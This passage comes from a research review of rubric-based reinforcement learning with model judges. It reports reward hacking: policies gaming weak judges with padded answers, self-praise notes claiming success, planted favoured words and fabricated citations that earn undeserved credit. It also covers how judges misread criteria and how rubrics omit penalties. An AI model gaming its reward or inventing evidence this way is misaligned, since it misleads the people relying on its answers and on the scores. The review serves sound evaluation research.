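The figures in the last two columns are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, although Mahmoud and colleagues label them false-positive and false-negative rates. A false-positive rate usually means the share of unmet criteria that a judge wrongly credits, which is higher. On medical test tasks, the panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available weight. If about three quarters of the criteria were unmet here too, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 14% of the unmet criteria,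 GPT-OSS-120B about 6% and Qwen3-30B-A3B about half.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how much of a judge's credit is undeserved. GPT-4o-mini credited 18.2 of the 25 criteria that the answers met and another 10.3 that they did not meet, so 36% of its credits were undeserved, compared with 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. Because a weak policy fails most criteria, a judge can agree with the panel on 83% of verdicts and still give more than a third of its credits by mistake.

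In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on an average of 79.36% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. That is close to the agreement between PRBench's experts, but these figures don't show how many of the disagreements gave an answer undeserved credit, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

### The exploitation rate

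A policy's score under its training judge can rise because its answers improve or because the judge gives it more undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test tasks per domain every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one of these checkpoints but not at the one before. The new credit counts as incorrect only if all three panel members reject it.

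**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria**

The verdicts on the bicarbonate question might change as follows between steps 100 and 125.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members crediting it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
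| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only one of them, the explanation, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The judge wrongly credited the steps of the calculation at both checkpoints, so that credit is not new and doesn't count. The credit for the patient's data is new, but one panel member accepts it, so it doesn't count as incorrect. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%.

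The panel's own score also requires unanimity, but here all three members must accept a criterion for it to earn its points. In the example, only the recommended dose would count. A split panel therefore lowers the panel's score without raising the exploitation rate, so the gap between the judge's score and the panel's tends to overstate judge error.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
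| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training under the weak judge, most of the new credit in both domains was undeserved. The judge's scores kept rising until the last checkpoint or the one before it, but the panel's scores did not. On the medical tasks, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. On the science tasks, it rose by only about 0.05 in total. Under the strong judge, the judge and panel scores stayed close.

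The medical run's starting rate of 39% is close to the 36% estimated from the weak judge's ordinary errors, so the increase to 65% is better evidence of hacking than the rate itself. But the rate could have risen either because the policy gained more undeserved credits or because it ran out of real improvements, which would leave fewer deserved credits in the total. Verdicts that change at random between checkpoints also count as new credits. However, random changes wouldn't make the judge's total score rise, and that score kept rising after the panel's score had stopped.

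More capable policies also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under that judge with 14B and 32B versions of the policy. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations using the physicians' criteria. This check used neither the training judges nor the panel. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. Training under the weak judge raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores for each step is 19%.

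The experiments used only one random seed per configuration, so we don't know how much a 1.6-point fall would vary from run to run. The general pattern is better supported, because the panel's scores stalled under the weak judge in both domains and the exploitation rate rose at all three policy sizes.

### How far to trust a panel of models

The exploitation rates depend on the panel models' verdicts, so the researchers checked them against those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each domain. They used macro-F1, on which a perfect judge would score 100. It measures accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two results.

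| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, the strong judge was as accurate as the panel of models checking it. Its exploitation rates of 15% to 28% may therefore partly reflect disagreements in which the panel was wrong. Some of the undeserved credit is probably real, since training favours answers that this judge grades too generously. The weak judge was clearly less accurate than the panel, but only by 4 to 6 points. All the answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models and the rubrics were different, so the results are weak evidence of how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained on a judge's grades.

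Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because a single panel member can prevent a credit from counting as incorrect. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel rarely rejects credits that an expert would allow. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that condition. When human experts found that a research plan failed a criterion, three model judges agreed with them 89% to 98% of the time. But the models were stricter than the experts overall, probably because the two groups treated partly satisfied criteria differently. A doctor might similarly accept some partial answers that all three panel members reject.

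Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, but that doesn't resolve the problem, because models can share the same mistakes. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared three frontier judges' scores for 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between their scores for individual answers averaged 0.72. Giving the judges the same rubric structure was enough to produce 62% of their total agreement, and they often scored the same surface features instead of the substance. In an experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) that included physician-graded HealthBench criteria, clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

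These problems make the exact exploitation rates uncertain, but they don't easily explain the difference between the judges. If the panel were simply too strict, the rates would be too high under both judges, but they wouldn't rise by 26 percentage points under the weak judge in medicine and stay level under the strong one. The HealthBench results also favour the strong judge, although they too depend on a model's grading.

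### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs by type of failure. For each credit, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations, and had it describe in one sentence what the judge had failed to check. They grouped these sentences into three failure modes, each with two subtypes, and a smaller model assigned every case to a subtype.

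One of the medical criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit an answer under each of the three modes:

- **Partial compound (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but doesn't mention dilution. The judge accepts one part of a criterion that has two.
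- **Implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says that a mild fall in haemoglobin is normal in pregnancy. The judge infers that the writer had dilution in mind and gives credit for a claim that the answer never makes.
- **Imprecise verification (29.4%).** The answer says that red cell mass increases more than plasma volume. This is the reverse of the required claim, but the judge gives credit because the answer discusses the right topic.

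In the most common subtype, at 32.9% of all cases, the criterion joins two requirements and the answer meets only one. In 21.1%, the answer matches only the criterion's topic, and in 17.9%, the judge infers a claim that the answer doesn't state. In another 16.6%, the answer makes the main claim but leaves out a required reason, contrast or qualification. In the remaining cases, the answer gives an incomplete list, such as two symptoms where the criterion requires three, or a related concept in place of the required one.

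An imprecise judge may do the most harm, because it can reward a false statement as much as a true one. With the other two modes, what the answer says may be correct. All three reward a policy for mentioning many relevant subjects without working any of them out. The policies' answers did become longer, especially under the weak judge. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since longer answers can also actually meet more criteria.

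The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which also barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from basic limits on how models check rubrics, since blind spots in one particular judge would have produced a different mix. The evidence for this is limited because both judges are OpenAI models and the three modes are broad enough to cover most ways of wrongly crediting an answer. GPT-5.4 was also told to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its subject matter, which would make medical and science errors look more alike.

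Splitting criteria can partly prevent the most common error. PRBench's rule of one test per criterion would split the pregnancy criterion into one for volume and another for dilution, so a judge could no longer credit both after finding only one. The judge could still infer claims the answer didn't make or match only the topic, and these two errors together are more common than the first.

### Biases planted in a judge

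Training against a real judge doesn't show which of its biases a policy has exploited, because a judge has many biases at once and the answers' true quality is unknown. CHERRL, the training environment that Wang and colleagues built for their planted-bias experiments, avoids this problem by using two copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only for the planted feature, which earns a bonus. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is trained on the combined score, while the researchers track the rubric score separately. The bonus is added to the whole answer's reward, so the experiments imitate a judge that a feature can sway but don't show which criteria that judge would misread.

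The researchers dated the start of hacking to when two conditions were met. The bonus had to raise the average reward by a minimum amount, which they set between 0.08 and 0.12, meaning that about 16% to 24% of answers were earning it. The planted feature also had to appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers, which they set between 15% and 30%. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the training step that came up most often.

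| Planted preference | Start, instruction-following tasks | Start, medical tasks | Produced on request before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | Step 116 (odds ratio 1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | Step 68 (1.02) | 98.67% |
| Set format | Step 301 (0.86) | No hacking | 66% |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) | 95% |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Policies discovered a bias later when the feature was less common in good answers, and this order held within both sets of tasks.

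This pattern rests on six runs, and the ratios depend on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the set format on instruction-following tasks and 0.78 for the favoured words on medical tasks, yet hacking began 210 steps earlier for the words than for the format. Wang and colleagues think hacking did not occur in the other two cases because polite closings are rare in instruction-following answers and rigid formats are rare in medical ones. They suspect that longer training would have led to hacking in those cases too.

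Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. Within 100 steps of the start of hacking, the behaviour that the planted bias rewarded had become at least 40% more frequent in five of the six runs. Policies trained on instruction-following tasks repeated the word "empower", and those trained on medical tasks closed with phrases such as "feel free". Policies rewarded for self-praise added notes claiming that the answer had satisfied the request. The policy in *AdvancedIF* had learned to do the same from an ordinary judge, so this bias doesn't have to be planted.

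The set format was the exception. It required a rigid three-part structure, which the policy produced in only 66% of 300 attempts even when told to use it. Tests with different bonus sizes support the view that this difficulty slowed the policy down. With a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, the format reached 30% of answers at almost the same time, between steps 311 and 312. For the favoured words on medical tasks, hacking began earlier as the bonus grew, at step 133, then 91, then 70. The words then took 29, 18 and 20 steps to spread from 20% to 60% of answers. A larger bonus therefore helped the policy discover an easy exploit sooner but did little to help it produce a difficult one.

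Hacking also reduced what the policies gained from training, though it didn't always leave them worse than before. On HealthBench, the policy that learned the favoured words scored 44.4 and the one that learned the blessing phrases scored 43.2. Both scored slightly higher than the untrained policy (42.8) but lower than the policy trained without a planted bias (47.4). A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would see an improvement and not notice that hacking had reduced it. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the policies that hacked their judges scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below both the untrained policy (31.7) and the policy trained without a bias (33.3).

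The clean score also comes from a model, but it matched human grading fairly well. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planted bonus is less realistic, because a real judge may raise its score for only some self-praising answers, and by less than half the maximum rubric score. CHERRL's step counts therefore can't predict when a policy would start to exploit an ordinary judge.

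## Criteria that are loosely worded or wrong

Even a perfect judge would reward bad answers if the criteria were loose or wrong. To find out which faults policies exploit, Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases from their training runs in which a worse answer outscored a better one. The tasks were medical, legal, financial and scientific, and a model had written all the rubrics.

### A census of exploits

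At each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each task and the judge scored them against the rubric. A language model acting as referee sorted the same answers into tiers of quality without seeing the rubric or the scores. On medical tasks, the researchers told it to judge as a senior physician would and to ignore length, formatting and confident tone. A task counted as a case if its top-scoring answer fell outside the best tier and an answer inside the best tier scored at least 0.15 lower. The researchers then compared the top-scoring answer, the exploit, with the lowest-scoring answer in the best tier.

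Language models also sorted the cases. They first read 480 cases in full and produced about 250 labels, which the researchers merged into a few categories. GPT-5.5 then examined every case, checking whether the supposedly better answer was better, which verdicts had caused the score gap, and whether those verdicts were correct. It assigned each case to the first category in the table that fit.

| Category | What happened | HealthBench Professional | PRBench | ProfBench | All |
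|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect pair | The exploit was at least as good as the other answer, or both failed alike | 12% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Faulty answer key | A criterion was wrong, outdated or allowed only one of several defensible choices | 9% | 14% | 32% | 14% |
| Fabricated citations | A criterion paid for evidence that the judge couldn't check | 10% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Missed negatives | No criterion penalized wrong or unsafe content | 33% | 39% | 22% | 33% |
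| Ambiguous wording | A criterion could be read weakly or strongly | 35% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Missed positives | No criterion rewarded something the task required | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Number of cases | | 7,032 | 3,473 | 1,642 | 12,147 |

The columns name the benchmark whose general description the task-writing model received. The benchmarks' own expert-written rubrics played no part.

The incorrect pairs are mistakes by the referee, which tended to favour longer or tidier answers and couldn't verify statutes or arithmetic. In one tax case, it preferred an answer that used a wrong threshold from a web page over one with correct calculations. Missed negatives account for 40% of the remaining cases, ambiguous wording for 35%, faulty answer keys for 17% and fabricated citations for 7%.

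The order of the categories affects these shares. GPT-5.5 considered missed negatives before ambiguous wording, and in about two thirds of the cases in either category it named the other as its second choice. If it had considered wording first, ambiguous wording could have been the largest category by a wide margin. The two faults often occur together because a missing penalty explains what is wrong with the exploit but not why it scored higher. To lead by 0.15, the exploit usually had to earn credit on a criterion where the better answer did not.

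The definition of a case also makes missed positives rare. If a rubric has no criterion for something valuable, an answer that includes it scores the same as one that leaves it out, and ties do not count as cases. Dai and colleagues conclude from the 1% share of missed positives that rubric writers gain more from checking what an answer states than from requiring more content, but their way of selecting cases would have produced a low share anyway.

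Two other features limit how far the census applies elsewhere. It has no category for judge error, so cases where the judge misapplied a clear criterion were probably counted as ambiguous wording. Most of the rubrics also had only two to four positive criteria when first written, so one verdict could move a score much further than in an expert's rubric of 20 criteria.

### Wording that an empty answer can satisfy

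A criterion is underspecified if an answer can satisfy its wording without meeting the standard its writer intended. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model-written criterion that required a definition of convergence without stating what convergence means. An answer that described the concept wrongly got full marks. They fixed the criterion by adding the definition.

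A common wrong definition of convergence for a sequence of numbers is that the terms keep getting closer to the limit. The terms of 1 + 1/n (2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on) keep getting closer to 0, but they never fall below 1, which is their limit. An answer that gives this wrong definition would still meet a criterion that only requires "a definition of convergence". To exclude it, the criterion has to require the definition to say that, for any distance, however small, all the terms from some point onwards lie within that distance of the limit.

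Other kinds of loose wording have the same effect. In the table, the "mentions" criterion and its repair come from Dai and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Fault | Criterion | Empty answer that meets it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions" | "Mentions the clinical significance of missed posterior displacement" | "Missed posterior displacement is clinically significant." | "Reports that roughly 30% of posterior sternoclavicular dislocations compress mediastinal structures" |
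| "In some way" | "Mentions in some way that bleeding risk matters" | "Bleeding risk should also be considered." | "States that the patient's earlier stomach bleed raises the risk of bleeding on a blood thinner" |
| Concept without content | "Refers to the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke-risk score" | "The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score can guide this decision." | "Gives the 82-year-old patient two points for age on the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score" |
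| Missing threshold | "Says when kidney disease means stopping metformin" | "Stop metformin if kidney function falls too low." | "States that metformin must stop if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30" |
| Two demands in one | "Advises watching his breathing and being ready to give CPR" | "Keep an eye on his breathing." (if the judge accepts half) | One criterion for watching his breathing and another for being ready to give CPR |

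The "mentions" criterion belonged to a task about injuries where the collarbone meets the breastbone. If the collarbone moves backwards, it can press on major blood vessels in the chest, so missing the injury is dangerous. The exploit earned full marks with broad statements about such injuries, while the better answer scored 0.47. A stricter judge could do little about this criterion, because it doesn't specify what the clinical significance is.

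A response can name a concept without applying it correctly. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, a history of falls and an earlier stomach or bowel bleed. The stroke-risk score gives two points for being 75 or older, but the exploiting response gave only one and lost no reward for the error. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without enough information to justify it. After a repair added criteria for the correct score and a justified dose, the policy's reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

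Requiring a threshold doesn't help much if the criterion leaves out the number. Dai and colleagues give their repair model an example of a good criterion, which requires the kidney-function threshold for stopping metformin "with the numeric value" but doesn't state the value. An answer that gives 45 would pass unless the judge knew that the threshold is 30.

When one criterion combines two requirements, the score for an answer that meets only part of it depends on how the judge treats partial answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rubricon*, a system that uses language models to write and refine rubrics. The question was about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts, and one criterion required advice to monitor his breathing and consciousness and to be prepared to start CPR. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer included the monitoring but not CPR. Claude Sonnet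 4.6's answer included CPR and listed loss of consciousness as a warning sign, but didn't explicitly say to monitor his breathing. Only Claude's answer got credit. Separate criteria would have shown what each answer left out.

An answer can meet a criterion that contains "or" by satisfying only the easiest option. For example, "Consult a kidney specialist" meets the criterion "Recommends an initial dose or advises consulting a specialist" but requires no knowledge of the dose. Removing the easy option fixes the criterion, unless consulting a specialist would be an adequate answer.

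### Wording that refuses a correct answer

The repaired criterion about the collarbone is too narrow. An answer could explain that the displaced bone may press on the windpipe and major blood vessels and still fail because it gives no percentage. Most doctors would probably find the explanation more useful than the percentage.

Dai and colleagues found two interchangeable medical notes that scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the criterion's term for a body part and the other used an accepted synonym. If half the answers in a training group used each term and were otherwise equal, the mean score would be 0.84, so answers with the criterion's term would have an advantage of +0.16 and those with the synonym −0.16. The policy would learn to prefer the criterion's term, which would raise its score without making its notes medically better.

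Narrow criteria can also penalize an answer for being direct. In the peanut example, Tkachenko and colleagues' system added a criterion against stating with certainty that the friend did or did not have anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Gemini's "could be anaphylaxis" passed, but Claude's "what you're describing is anaphylaxis" failed. Claude's answer scored higher under the physicians' rubric, 0.338 to 0.208. Under the generated rubric, it led by 0.042 before the system added this criterion and three others, and trailed by 0.024 afterward. It led again, by 0.056, after the system removed this criterion and several others.

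A second example concerned whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, would be available in a Nigerian village. Three generated criteria favoured the answer that physicians' criteria scored lower:

- One required the answer to say that it didn't replace a consultation. GPT-5.2 Thinking's answer failed, although it told the reader which procedures needed a trained clinician, while Gemini 3 Flash's answer passed.
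- Another applied only if the answer mentioned lidocaine's status as an essential medicine. GPT-5.2's answer never mentioned it, but the judge failed the answer anyway.
- The last prohibited promoting brand names. In one of three gradings, the judge failed GPT-5.2's answer for giving Xylocaine as another name for the drug.

Together, these criteria gave Gemini's answer an advantage of 4.3 weighted points. The judge seems to have erred on the second and third criteria, but clearer wording would have made those errors less likely. A criterion that begins "if the response mentions" should also specify how to score a response that doesn't.

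Reference answers are another source of narrow criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare candidate answers with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which risked penalizing other correct answers.

### Criteria with the wrong content

The main problem with a loosely worded criterion is that a worse answer can meet it as well as a good one. If the criterion is wrong, correct answers lose points, and training makes them less likely. In one of Dai and colleagues' finance tasks, the rubric used a tax rate that a newer rule had replaced by the date of the transaction, so a model that looked up the current rate lost points for stating it.

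Some criteria are wrong only because they require one of several defensible choices. In one clinical case, all three rubric criteria restated one side of a disputed question about treatment. An answer that used the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side scored 0.00.

Financial conventions create the same problem even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a task asks for the present value of $100 million a year for five years at a 10% discount rate. If the money arrives at the end of each year, the value is $379 million. If it arrives evenly through the year, analysts often discount from the middle of each year, which gives $398 million. A criterion that requires $379 million penalizes the second method, although the task never said when the money would arrive.

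Faulty keys accounted for 32% of the cases in the run based on ProfBench's description, compared with 9% in the medical runs. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rubrics, which were short lists of reference numbers that the task-writing model had calculated and never checked. If a model gets each number right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, 27% of three-number keys contain at least one mistake. The share of faulty keys also rose during training, from 28% in the first half of the cases to 35% in the second. The researchers think training removed the easier faults and left those the system could not check.

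The census probably misses some faulty keys, because a wrong key produces a case only if the referee ranks the correct answer above the one that matches the key. If the referee makes the same mistake as the rubric's writer, it puts the correct answer in a lower tier and no case arises.

Experts also write poor criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, from their experiments because some of the expert-written criteria were vague or hedged and the rubrics were inconsistent about numerical precision. If a criterion gives a yield of 12.3%, a judge can't reliably grade an answer of 12% unless the rubric specifies how close is close enough.

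Dai and colleagues recommend running the arithmetic as code, looking up the applicable rule, and writing conditional criteria where the task leaves a choice open. For the valuation, a conditional criterion could accept $379 million with year-end discounting or $398 million with mid-year discounting, if the answer states which it used. Disputed medical questions are harder to handle this way. A criterion that accepts either treatment "with a sound justification" is still loose, because the judge must decide what counts as sound.

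### Evidence that the judge cannot check

Requiring specific evidence can reward fabrication, even though it seems like a good defence against vague answers. One medical rubric in the census required named studies with their sample sizes and relapse rates, on a question that no such trials had addressed. The exploit cited invented studies and scored 0.69, while the honest answer stated that there were no trials and scored 0.14.

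The judge could check that the names and numbers in the exploit had the right form, but it could not look them up. Fabricated citations made up 10% of the medical cases and almost none of the others. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the medical research tasks, which invite criteria about evidence. GPT-5.5 sorted the cases using the recorded tasks, rubrics, answers and verdicts, so it may have missed some convincing fabrications.

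If the rubric's writer knows of a relevant trial, the criterion can name it and state its result, which leaves the policy nothing to invent. If the writer doesn't know whether one exists, the judge needs a search tool, and the rubric should give credit for correctly reporting that there is no evidence. The criterion "Cites at least two studies" neither names a trial nor gives credit for reporting that there is no evidence, and a policy can satisfy it with any two plausible titles.

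### Rules for writing a criterion

Yang and colleagues require criteria to be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. PRBench similarly requires each criterion to test one thing, contain the information needed to apply it, and not repeat another. One test is whether a response could fail any one criterion while meeting all the others. Tkachenko and colleagues also want every criterion to have an explicit condition for passing and to make sense without reference to another.

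Dai and colleagues' system developed more detailed drafting rules over seventeen versions. The rules ban verbs such as "addresses", "discusses", "mentions" and "covers". Each criterion must be a claim that can be true or false and that connects two things, such as a finding and its interpretation, or a condition and the action it calls for. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response could meet the criterion "explains why the first correction should be partial" by saying "for safety". Under these rules, the criterion would become "states that the first correction is partial because replacing the whole deficit at once risks overshooting".

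That criterion shows how the rules can conflict. It contains a recommendation and a reason, so the atomic rule, applied strictly, would split it in two. An answer could then meet both criteria by mentioning partial correction in one paragraph and overshooting in another, without connecting them. Keeping the two together preserves the connection, but the judge may then give credit to an answer that meets only half the criterion, which was the most common kind of misreading in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The writer has to decide which risk matters more for each criterion.

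Overlap is also hard to remove automatically. Tkachenko and colleagues asked language models several times to flag duplicate criteria. Removing every criterion flagged in any call would have discarded criteria that checked different things, while removing only those flagged in every call left duplicates in place.

The evidence that self-contained criteria help weaker judges is limited. Yang and colleagues had five judges score pairs of answers using ordinary model-written rubrics and their revised rubrics, and measured how often the better answer scored higher. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, gained most, rising from 63.4% to 71.5%. They suggest that the revised criteria supplied knowledge the judge lacked. But the other judges' relative gains were not much smaller, and on a set of difficult chat questions GPT-4o-mini gained least. The revisions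 also changed much more than whether the criteria were self-contained.

Whether a criterion is clear depends on who reads it. ProfBench's annotators agreed closely with one another, but when Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts regrade 367 of the benchmark's criteria, the non-experts matched the experts' verdicts only 64% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.281. GPT-5 mini matched the experts on 72.5%. The non-experts may not have understood the answers, or the experts may have shared conventions that they never wrote into the criteria. In that case, a judge would also have to guess them.

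A criterion can follow all of these rules and still be false. For example, a criterion with the outdated tax rate can be atomic, self-contained and different from all the others. Yang and colleagues also instruct their models not to exclude alternative correct answers, but a model can allow only for alternatives it recognizes. Rules for individual criteria also don't help catch errors that no criterion covers, which are the largest category in the census.

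## Missing negative requirements

An answer can meet every criterion and still contain false, unsafe or useless content that no criterion penalizes. In a simple example from Yang and colleagues, an answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The model-written rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

In expert work, an error that the rubric doesn't penalize can matter more than anything it checks. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks required a market-entry report, and its three criteria covered only the arithmetic for estimating market size. The exploit answer treated the whole market as the firm's revenue and recommended entering immediately. It scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32. In a medical coding task, the exploit answer gave an external cause code, which records how an injury happened, as the principal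 diagnosis. Coding rules forbid this, but the rubric required only that the code appear, and the answer met all four criteria.

Such cases made up a third of Dai and colleagues' census. But the census included only cases in which a worse answer had already won, so it can't show whether training on such rubrics makes a policy's answers worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this directly.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

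They compared the answers of the medical policy trained under the strong judge with those of the untrained model on 500 tasks. The three panel models applied each task's rubric to the answers, and also rated them without a rubric, from 1 to 7, on five qualities and overall. In the rubric-free comparison, the panel saw each pair in both orders so that neither answer benefited from its position.

The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of tasks when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. Majority votes produced a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 tasks. On 304 of these, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

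| Rubric-free rating (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but every other rating fell, conciseness by far the most. Comparing all four runs suggests that judge error and missing penalties both contribute to the decline. Under the weak judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. Under the strong judge, it still fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science.

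The rubric-free instructions partly favoured the shorter answers. They told the panel to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale also counted errors, with a 7 for none, a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so its correctness rating would have fallen even if the share of wrong claims had stayed the same.

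When answers to the same task met more presence-based criteria, they tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Much of the increase in false claims therefore seems to come from answers making more claims overall. A lower rating for the longer answer is reasonable, because a patient who reads it has more false statements to act on. But the lower rating doesn't show that the policy became less reliable per claim.

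The results were more favourable on HealthBench, where the same training run raised the policy's score under the physicians' criteria by about 10 percentage points. When the panel rated the answers without a rubric, the overall rating still fell, but only from 4.64 to 4.41. The HealthBench answers had also grown less in length, by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against experts on individual criteria, not on overall preferences, so we don't know which answers doctors would have chosen.

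### What the criteria paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics explain the reversal. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, about 26 per task, by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require the judge to confirm that content is true or that a fault is absent, made up 8.6%. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so under an absence-based criterion an answer gained points for avoiding a fault instead of losing points for having one.

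| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
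| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gains came on criteria that an answer can meet with little medical knowledge. Criteria for safety disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight but accounted for about 22% of the total gain, and a single sentence advising the reader to see a doctor would meet many of them. Criteria for specific facts carried almost half the weight, but scores on them improved much less.

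Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Answers got longer as they met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no such link with meeting absence-based criteria. None of the runs changed the balance between the two kinds of criteria while holding everything else fixed. They propose reweighting the criteria and adding targeted penalties as the next experiments.

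In the closest existing experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed every negative criterion from their training rubrics and found no benefit from penalties. But they measured the result on HealthBench, which is poorly suited to this question because 76.1% of its weight goes to presence-based criteria.

### Can faults be listed?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics neglect faults because merits are easier to list. A writer can list the facts, warnings and headings that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading, padded, irrelevant, overconfident or subtly false. In the bicarbonate question, for example, one initial dose is about right, but there is no limit to the number of wrong doses an answer could give.

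This argument is too strong where the rubric already covers the subject. If a criterion awards 5 points for a dose of about 150 milliequivalents, a response that gives any other dose doesn't earn them, even though the criterion lists no wrong doses. Dai and colleagues mostly repaired their rubrics this way. About four fifths of the criteria they accepted as repairs were positive, and most of these required the correct statement in place of the exploit's wrong one. They told the repair model that positive criteria were the stronger repair, which probably raised that share.

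Positive criteria don't catch errors on subjects the rubric doesn't cover. An answer could recommend the right dose, include a made-up claim about a dangerous drug interaction, and still keep all its points. The Paris answer has the same problem, because the question wasn't about continents.

Absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics generated automatically by models. Part of the imbalance therefore comes from who wrote the rubrics, although even the physicians gave most of the weight to content that should be present.

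A writer can also cover any number of errors with one sentence, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements." The writer doesn't have to foresee the errors, but the judge has to find them. The argument that faults can't be listed is therefore right about specific errors that nobody anticipated, but a rubric can still penalize errors that fit a general description or that a developer has observed in the policy's answers.

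### What a penalty does to the score

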